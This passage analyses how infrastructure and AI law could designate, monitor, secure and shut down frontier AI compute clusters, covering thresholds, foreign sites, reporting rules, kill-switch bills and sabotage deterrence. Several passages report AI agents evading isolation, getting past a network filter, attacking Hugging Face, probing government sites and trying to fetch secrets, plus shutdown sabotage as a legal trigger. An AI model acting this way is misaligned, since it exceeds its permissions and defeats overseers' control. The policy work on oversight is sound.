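The European and Australian tests would not cover the largest of the three sites. That makes sense if the aim is to keep services running, but it makes much less sense if the aim is to stop a foreign state from copying the model weights.

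The European result could also change even if the machines stayed the same. If the developer sold the campus to a landlord and rented it back, the landlord would be providing a data-centre service to someone else, and NIS2 would apply. OpenAI already has this kind of arrangement at Abilene. A developer that owned its campus could also come under NIS2 by selling cloud services from another site, because the directive's security duties extend to the systems a covered company uses for its own operations.

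Customers of the inference site buy answers rather than space in a building, so the developer could argue that the building is in-house, and European regulators would have to decide whether selling access to a model counts as a cloud service. There is a similar doubt in British law. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) lists an amendment that Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed to find out whether the bill's definition of digital services includes generative AI. This matters less in Britain because the inference site would qualify on power alone. But the British bill would exempt commercial services for the government to the extent that they handle secret or top-secret information, so the ministries' most sensitive work would fall outside these duties.

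The rental site could come under two sets of British rules. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise its owner as a data centre provider. The Information Commission might also supervise the owner as a cloud provider, though monthly rental may not meet the bill's definition of cloud computing, which requires the service to be available on demand and by self-service. Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude data centres that exist only to deliver another regulated service, so that companies don't have duplicate duties for the same operations.

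Under the American draft, a large developer using the rental site would have to report a serious intrusion, but a start-up below the size limit might not have to, even if it had trained a valuable model there.

Britain's thresholds would cover all three sites without distinguishing between them. A minister told the Commons committee that officials had set the thresholds to capture data centres whose disruption could have the greatest impact, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Power is a fair proxy for impact at ordinary data centres, because a larger building usually serves more customers. But a training campus can use a gigawatt and have no customers. It would still be subject to duties meant to keep an essential service running, even though its owner would be the only user.

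### Electrical power

A law for frontier clusters could keep Britain's power test and raise the threshold. Power is a practical measure because officials can check it against grid connections and permits, and owners know before building whether a site will qualify.

However, a power test covers many sites that have little to do with frontier AI. Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026, applies to data-centre operators that need at least 10 megawatts or earn an average of at least $100 million a year from local users. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet at least one of these thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The 70 have a combined capacity of just over 1.6 gigawatts, less than twice that of Colossus 2. A threshold that suits a country's ordinary data centres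 will not identify frontier clusters, and most of the operators it covers will be cloud and hosting companies.

Some important sites would be too small to meet the legal threshold. A single rack that runs a large model draws roughly an eighth of Britain's lower threshold, so a building could hold a complete copy of the weights and fall outside the law. The UK government's *Data centres* factsheet gives, as part of its case for the bill, the failure of two data centres serving a National Health Service trust in the heatwave of July 2022. The failure took down most clinical systems at three hospitals. If a trust ran such data centres for itself, the law would cover them only at 10 megawatts or above, far more than a hospital's computers normally use. The trust would still have security duties as a health provider, which suggests that regulating the hospital can work better than regulating the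 building.

Owners have more reason to split a site when the threshold is high. A developer would need more than 1,000 separate locations to bring a 1-gigawatt campus below 1 megawatt per site. With a threshold of 500 megawatts, three sites of about 333 megawatts would be enough. Microsoft already links distant sites to work on one training job. The British bill counts "a group of structures" as one data centre, which should stop an owner from dividing a campus into small halls on paper, but it does not specify how close together the structures must be.

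The measure of power can also be ambiguous. The bill counts the maximum power available to the equipment, while the government's factsheet refers to the supply to installed equipment during normal operation. A half-empty hall could have twice the load under the bill's definition as under the factsheet's. Courts would follow the bill, but an owner might use the difference to dispute whether a site near the threshold is covered.

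A fixed power threshold would miss increasingly capable clusters as chips improve. If computing per watt doubled in two years, a 100-megawatt site in 2028 could do as much computing as a 200-megawatt site in 2026. The British government says it will be able to adjust the scope over time.

### Computing capacity

Some AI reporting rules already use thresholds based on computing power. A designation law could do the same by adding up the speed of a site's AI chips, for example as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. This would exclude cloud buildings that mainly store data or run ordinary programs, and would not count electricity that contributes little to AI work.

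Measuring computing power and measuring electricity use can give different results for the same building. Abilene has the computing power of about a million H100s and 824 megawatts of computing equipment, which is about 1,200 H100s' worth per megawatt. With chips of the same generation as Abilene's, the 300-megawatt rental site would have the computing power of about 360,000 H100s. If it still held actual H100s, which each need about 1.4 kilowatts including their share of the servers and network, it would have only about 214,000. A threshold of 250,000 H100s' worth of computing power would cover the site in the first case but not in the second, although its electricity use would be the same.

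A computing threshold could mistakenly cover scientific supercomputers, such as those that forecast the weather, unless legislators exempted them or counted only the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. It would also miss a small site that holds a copy of a model's weights. Officials would find computing capacity harder to check than power use, because a satellite image shows the cooling equipment on a roof but not which chips are inside.

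Splitting is a greater problem here because a developer can rent from several companies. Four owners might each hold 100,000 H100s' worth of chips without knowing that the same developer had connected all four sites for one training run. The law would have to require reports from the developer as well as the owners. It would also need a rule for sites that can work together but usually don't, since operators can connect or separate them in software.

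A computing threshold would probably become outdated fastest. If training methods kept improving at the rate that researchers from Epoch AI and MIT estimated for 2012 to 2023, after two years a cluster with an eighth of the threshold's computing power could train a model as capable as one that had needed the full amount. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep covering such clusters, but it would then cover more ordinary businesses each year. If they raised it to keep up with bigger clusters, they would exclude more of the smaller ones that could train equally capable models.

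### The service supported

Officials could instead ask who would suffer if the site failed. Baroness Kidron proposed adding such a test to the British bill. Under her amendment, Ofcom could regulate a data centre of any size if an incident there would be likely to significantly affect the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. Ofcom would consider the site's customers and its links to essential services.

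The bill already has a similar test for suppliers. According to the *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a regulator could designate a company as a "critical supplier" if a cyber incident affecting it could disrupt an essential or digital service and that disruption was likely to significantly harm the economy or society. This could apply to a developer whose model hospitals use, even if it owned no data centre. Lord Ravensdale wanted regulators to also consider how many essential services relied on the supplier and how easily they could replace it. His amendment would improve the test, because a supplier's important customers might still manage without it, even if there are many of them.

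Without that check, officials could designate a site because a ministry uses it to summarise meetings, even though a clerk could do the job nearly as well. They could also miss real dependence, because managers do not always know what their staff use. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, and all but one reported that staff were using AI tools without approval. None described safety-critical use, so the immediate danger may be small. But a provider would struggle to know that a water company relied on its model if the company's own managers didn't know. The knowledge requirement in Australian law also gives an operator some reason to limit what it asks its customers.

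Splitting an inference service across several sites makes the service more reliable and each site less critical if the hospitals using it would hardly notice the loss of any one site. Splitting the service evades the legal test only if the sites share a hidden weakness, such as the same login system, or if none has room for the others' traffic. Regulators would therefore need to examine the whole service as well as each site.

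The service test does not need updating as chips improve, but its result for a site can change within minutes if an operator redirects traffic. Officials could handle this by designating the service and requiring the developer to keep a current record of the sites that support it.

### The sensitivity of the model

None of these tests directly addresses theft. To address it, legislators could impose duties wherever a company stores the weights of a model that would be dangerous if stolen. Ministers could not easily do this with the British bill's power to add new activities by regulation. DSIT explains that an activity must be essential to the UK economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society, and training an unreleased model would be unlikely to meet either condition.

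The American export controls of June 2026 named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but they governed who could use the models, not how well Anthropic guarded its buildings. A security law could list models in the same way and cover every place that held a copy, including small offices and backup stores.

The list would include some models by mistake, because developers and officials have to judge in advance what a thief could do with them. An overcautious official might add a model that no longer offered much more than anyone could download. A model still in training could be left off the list, since nobody can fully test its abilities until it is nearly complete, and by then someone may have copied a checkpoint. Legislators could respond by protecting every checkpoint of a training run likely to produce a listed model.

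A developer might try to avoid the law by splitting the weights among several buildings so that none held a complete model. The law could easily prevent this by applying its duties to the developer and to all parts of the weights. A developer might also train a smaller imitation under another name and claim that the list didn't cover it. Officials would then have to test the imitation and compare its abilities with those of the original.

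Under this test, officials would have to update the list of covered models constantly. They would have to assess new models within days or weeks and remove old ones when freely available models matched them. Better tools can also make a model more dangerous after its release, so a decision to leave it off the list could become outdated even though its weights had not changed.

The next table shows the results of all four tests for the invented sites and for one addition, a small backup store that holds only a copy of a sensitive model's weights. The thresholds are illustrative.

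| Site | Power above 200 MW | Computing above 250,000 H100s' worth | Supports an essential service | Holds a sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, once training produces one |
| Inference site | No | No | Yes | Only if it runs one |
| Rental site | Yes | Depends on the age of its chips | Depends on its tenants | Depends on its tenants |
| Backup store | No | No | No | Yes |

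A single designation with one threshold would therefore put some duties on the wrong sites. Legislators would do better to give each duty its own test. Rules about sudden changes in electricity demand should depend on a site's power use, continuity duties on the services it supports, and protection against theft on the model it holds. Computing capacity is a less useful test for each of these duties, but officials could use it to identify sites that might soon hold a sensitive model.

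### Clusters abroad

All these tests assume that the cluster is within the country's jurisdiction. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) considers what happens when it is not. It is the first paper in a series funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which has a large stake in the issue. Developers have good reasons to build abroad, including cheap energy, looser siting rules and money from Gulf investors. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements for frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

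A data centre in another country operates under that country's laws. Brookings notes that the host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and that even close allies may use these powers in ways that do not suit the United States. Brookings does not discuss designation, but foreign jurisdiction seems to limit its effect too. The United States could designate an Emirati cluster as critical infrastructure, but without the Emirates' consent it could not inspect the site or order the local utility to restore its power first.

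The United States has listed foreign sites before. A 2009 State Department cable named mines, undersea cables and medicine factories around the world whose loss would harm the country. The list helped officials understand what the country depended on, but it gave them no authority over the owners. WikiLeaks published the list in 2010, which also showed potential attackers what to target.

Britain's power thresholds apply only to data-centre services provided in the United Kingdom, so they would not cover a cluster in Texas, however many British hospitals used it. But the bill's rules for cloud services apply to providers that serve the British market from anywhere in the world. Regulators could therefore impose duties on a foreign developer through the service it sold in Britain. Future regulations under the bill could allow fines of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of turnover, whichever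 is higher, but a fine would not let officials inspect the Texan site or keep it running.

American law may also have some reach abroad. Covington reports that it is still unclear whether CIRCIA will apply to companies or infrastructure outside the United States. If it does, an American developer might have to tell CISA about a break-in at its Emirati site. The report could help CISA warn other companies, but local police and courts would control any investigation there.

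Host countries can also use clusters for political influence. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, the host governments could apply pressure during a diplomatic dispute, and moving the sites would be expensive. Most other countries already face this risk from the United States. When Washington ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals in June 2026, Britain or Australia could not have restored access by designating the models' data centres as critical infrastructure.

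Physical protection also depends on the host country. Brookings points out that a negotiated agreement cannot guarantee a site's safety, since the Emirates could promise to defend an American cluster and still fail to stop a large drone attack. If many training clusters were in one region, the United States might feel obliged to defend them itself, much as the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan affects American security policy now.

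A country that cannot designate a foreign cluster can still reduce its dependence on that cluster. It could require hospitals and ministries to arrange a second supplier at home, or pay a developer to keep a copy of the model and enough spare chips within its borders. Governments with more bargaining power, such as the United States, could also settle, before construction starts, which models a company may train or store abroad.

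## Whether infrastructure law would help govern compute

Compute governance uses AI chips and data centres to observe, restrict or steer AI development. Its supporters want governments to know who owns the largest clusters and what runs on them. An infrastructure regime could supply some of this information, because officials who can identify a frontier cluster well enough to protect it can also monitor it. But such regimes usually aim to keep facilities running, and the safest response to a dangerous AI system may be to stop it.

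### Why compute is a point of oversight

A frontier cluster is much harder to hide than model weights, which fit on a few disks, or a new training technique, which may fit in an email. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies because training depends on huge, costly sites and scarce chips. He finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

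Computing power is also easy to measure. The number of operations a cluster performs is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the running time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁶, a common legal threshold for frontier models, in about 29 days. An official who knows how many chips a site holds, and how long they have run, can therefore estimate, without seeing any code, the most training that could have happened there.

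Training compute measures the effort put into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Governments use it because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less persuasive if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if companies could spread training across many sites. Algorithms have been improving quickly, and Microsoft already links distant sites. Monitoring the biggest clusters would still show who could train the most demanding models first, but not who could later match those models with far fewer chips.

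### What an infrastructure regime could supply

The British cyber bill would give regulators a basic register of data-centre operators. The minister Kanishka Narayan told the bill committee that operators would have to submit key details such as names and addresses (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2026). To govern compute, officials would also need to know the number and type of chips, the main tenants, and any fast links to other sites. Adding these items to a form that operators already had to fill in would be a modest change, and much easier than passing a new law.

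The bill would also require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A Lords amendment paper from the UK Parliament shows that the bill's definition of a "data centre incident" included events that could have had a significant impact, as well as those that did. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing the near misses. Reporting them is a burden for an operator with a faulty pump, but they could be the most useful reports about AI, because a report that an agent almost escaped its test environment would alert officials before anyone is harmed.

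Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* adds that operators would have to take security measures and deal proactively with regulators. An inspector checking the locks and cooling could also count the racks. The law would have to let the regulator share that count with officials who oversee AI, since agencies often cannot reuse information collected for another purpose. The bill would also let ministers give binding directions to regulated companies on national security grounds.

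American sector status would supply much less, since it gives officials no right to inspect a cluster or direct its owner.

### Reporting rules written for AI

The United States has already tried to create a register of frontier clusters under a rule written for AI. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require reports on large models and clusters. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Anyone who acquired or built a cluster theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. The order counted only chips in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second. About 100,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁰ threshold, and the Abilene campus has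 roughly ten times as much computing power.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Designating AI as a critical-infrastructure sector would not restore these duties.

Belfield wrote while the order was still in force. He sorted the requirements on companies into four groups and suggested how governments could build on each. The last column compares his proposals with a regime like the British one.

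| Duty in 2024 | Belfield's next steps | What infrastructure law could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the government before a frontier training run | A risk assessment, then possibly a regulator's approval | Almost nothing, because the duties do not depend on what a run is for |
| Describe physical security and cybersecurity | Stricter, codified standards, with help from intelligence agencies | A great deal, including security audits |
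| Report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs | Anonymised usage reports, then inspections | A list of sites and a way to inspect them, but no reports on use |
| Share the results of safety tests | Independent tests, then possibly a regulator's approval before release | Nothing |

Usage reports need not reveal a company's secrets. In one design Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Belfield would also make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance, which would worry a developer far more than a fine.

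The European Union's AI Act comes closest to combining rules for the model with rules for the site. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. This duty could cover the training campus that NIS2 probably misses, if the developer offers the model in Europe. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

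California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers that train a model above it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and developers start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News. Both laws regulate the company that trains the model, so officials would learn little from them about a landlord such as Crusoe.

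### What infrastructure law leaves out

Infrastructure rules guard a service against hackers, power cuts, broken equipment, human error and physical damage, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. They protect the cluster itself, so a site could meet all of them while its owner trained a model that helped criminals hack hospitals.

Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged some 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of them carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An infrastructure regulator could have heard about the attack from Hugging Face, but it would have had no obvious reason to visit the site where the agents were running, because the chips there could have been working perfectly.

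The British government has since tried to extend its bill to such cases. On 12 October it announced that it would explore stronger protection for essential services against AI, and ways to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The amendment it tabled a week later would reach further than most infrastructure law. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She expects it to apply to developers through the bill's rules on critical suppliers.

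Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and that more regulation could delay access to them. She cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Those delays came before the new clause, so the research doesn't measure how much this power would add to them.

Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, makes the opposite complaint in *Cyber security*. He writes that the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but that reporting near misses remains voluntary. HelmGuard found an agent trying to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but its defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report. When MPs debated the bill in late November, the minister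 could not immediately give an example of what the clause would cover.

Expertise is a further problem, because a data-centre regulator would have the right to ask questions but few staff who could judge the answers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no statutory powers of its own, and Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on the subject. If Parliament kept the two bodies separate, it would need to let the regulator send the institute into a site, or at least share its findings with the institute.

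### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work. OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

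In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause its other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

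A continuity duty would probably not have obstructed the pauses in training, because no hospital or bank was using the unfinished models. The British bill would not have obstructed them either, because a data centre provides space, power and cooling, which remain available when a tenant leaves its chips idle. Only a cruder law that required the cluster itself to keep running, or set a deadline for restarting it, would cause a problem. OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in its safeguards, and nobody could have said when that would be.

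Public inference is a harder case. The September announcement included inference with tools, in which a model can run programs or act on other systems. If a hospital used such an agent to update patient records, pausing it would interrupt the hospital's work, and a continuity duty would require the developer to restore the service even though it had judged the agent unsafe. Press reports mainly described a pause in training and do not show that an essential service lost an agent. The danger will grow if hospitals come to rely on agents, but that reliance would also strengthen the case for a continuity duty.

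A duty to maintain service could also discourage pauses without forbidding them. A developer that expected to justify every interruption to a regulator might wait for better evidence before stopping a suspicious model. With good continuity planning, customers would already have an older model or a manual procedure ready, so the developer could stop the new model sooner and harm fewer people.

### Orders to shut down

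Governments could also order a shutdown themselves. On 23 July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use this ability in what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen (2026), *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

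The Secretary would act through CISA, so the agency that protects critical infrastructure would also deliver the orders to stop. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that an order would have to be proportionate. Officials might first require the company to disable one ability or reduce the model's computing power. They could also require the company to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The company would carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, and face audits or inspections afterwards. Triggers for an order include a model's sabotage of a shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

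The bill would cover systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, that sum buys 40 million chip-hours, or roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent of top speed. As prices fell, $100 million would buy more computing, so the threshold would rise without any change in the law. The company must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. That condition could exclude an unreleased model, yet Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes the models that attacked Hugging Face as experimental. Congress would need to cover models under development to deal with a similar attack.

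Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also feared a "false baseline of safety", in which companies would meet the official standard and do no more. His first objection is strong for an attack that lasts minutes but weaker for one like July's, in which the agents were active for days. ARI supports the bill, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident*, so it evidently sees no contradiction between protecting AI and being able to stop it.

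In *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Sobel (2026) proposed letting British ministers shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if it contributed to an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. ControlAI, the campaign group that published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked with him on the text. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. The High Court could vary or cancel some of their emergency actions, or award compensation.

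These safeguards are worth copying, but closing a site that rents out compute could cut off a hospital and a bank along with the dangerous model. Closure may also fail to stop the model because, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) points out, operators can move inference to other sites more easily than training. Ministers could probably halt a training run by closing its campus, but to halt a model in public use they would need the developer to withdraw it everywhere.

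The government rejected a similar amendment from Lord Clement-Jones in September. It said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). That is a good reason not to rely on a British kill switch alone, but it does not apply to a dangerous system running in a British data centre, where local powers would work best.

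### Continuity with a safety exemption

A law could serve both aims if its continuity duty applied to named services. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The developer would have to keep scheduling available at an agreed minimum level, but would not have to keep any particular model or building running. If the agent began to conceal its actions, the developer could withdraw it at once and switch the hospitals to an older model without tools, or to a procedure that staff had practised.

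The law would also need to protect a developer that stopped a service because it reasonably believed that continuing it could cause serious harm. The developer would have to tell the regulator promptly, keep its records and explain its reasons. Otherwise a company could claim safety reasons for an ordinary outage or for dropping an unprofitable customer. Someone other than the official responsible for continuity of service should review the decision, since that official would have a reason to blame the company for every interruption.

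Nuclear power already works in a similar way. Reactors belong to one of America's 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, yet operators must shut them down, or take another approved step, when the conditions for safe operation are not met. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also order a plant to close, as it did in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The electricity system can withstand such orders because grid operators keep enough spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of a large plant. AI companies have little spare capacity, so a shutdown law for AI would depend more on older models and manual work.

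American energy law also shows how a power to keep services running can override other rules. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a power plant to keep running in an emergency, and the operator is not liable if obeying the order means breaking environmental law. In May 2025 the Secretary used this power to keep open a Michigan coal plant that was about to close. If Congress created a similar power over AI services without a safety exemption, officials could order a developer to keep running a model it wanted to withdraw.

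### Sabotage as deterrence

Foreign governments may want to stop a cluster too, and some strategists think that could make the world safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

The argument starts from the fear that a state with AI far more capable than people could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop an all-out attempt to build such AI. They could escalate from spying and covert tampering to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and then to missile strikes. Since each government knows this, none should expect to win a race without interference, so each has a reason to hold back. The argument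 assumes that rivals can find the clusters and easily damage them.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model a similar contest, in which each country builds up its chips, electricity, water and skilled workforce while its rival tries to degrade them. They cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example. But the model is qualitative, and it describes why states might attack without testing whether the threat of attack makes anyone slow down. After the Gulf strikes, the Emirates reportedly considered burying and dispersing their AI campus, which suggests that a threatened government may harden its clusters instead of slowing down.

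The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to attack first. A government that misread its rival's progress could start a war over an ordinary training run.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that a satellite can show a growing campus, but not an algorithmic discovery that suddenly makes its chips far more productive. Deterrence does not require perfect knowledge, since a state may hold back because it fears discovery. But mistakes would do serious harm, whether a rival missed a real advance or reacted to one that hadn't happened. Damage to one site may also delay a developer only briefly if it keeps a recent checkpoint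 elsewhere and can rent other chips.

If MAIM is right, protecting frontier training with air defences, underground data centres and backup sites would weaken the threat of sabotage that discourages states from racing. A rival might even attack before these protections were finished. Protecting model weights from criminals and terrorists would still make sense, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends it. But security strong enough to keep out foreign spies would also deny rivals information that might reassure them.

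If the critics are right, the case for hardening is stronger, because a cluster that could survive a first strike would give an enemy less reason to launch one and give leaders more time to check whether an alarm was false. The critics' case is more convincing because it does not require governments to judge correctly, in secret and under pressure, when a rival's research has become intolerable. But a government that suddenly fortified its largest training site could appear to be preparing to race. Hardening the sites that serve hospitals would be less provocative, as long as outsiders could tell that they were not being used for training.

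### Registers and international verification

An international limit on training would need a way to check that states complied. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for an agreement under which independent experts could check that developers were managing the risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A national register of clusters could support such an agreement by giving inspectors a list of declared sites to visit.

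Inspectors could do much more if they had records of individual chips as well as site addresses. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, tracking its ownership and auditing chips at random. If 1 per cent of a site's registered chips were missing, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. At a site with 500,000 H100s, 1 per cent would be 5,000 chips, which would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The inspector would therefore have a good chance of catching the diversion long before the missing chips could train a model of that size.

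Inspectors can confirm that the chips are present without learning what they are used for. An operator could declare a site with 100,000 H100s for inference and still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations there in a month. Inspectors would therefore need usage reports or some other technical check on the type of work, and an ordinary infrastructure register provides neither.

Governments would also have to share the list with rivals, which infrastructure law usually discourages. Telecompaper reports that the British government wants its cyber bill to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A treaty that included China would need an exception. Enemies have shared such information before. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged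 lists of them every January since 1992. The locations of most frontier clusters are already public, so they would be easier to list than secret nuclear sites.

The difficult cases would be the clusters that a government left off its register. Inspectors could look for these through chip sales, electricity records and the heat that large sites give off. The register would let them exclude declared sites from the search, but they would still need the right to demand an explanation for any others they found.
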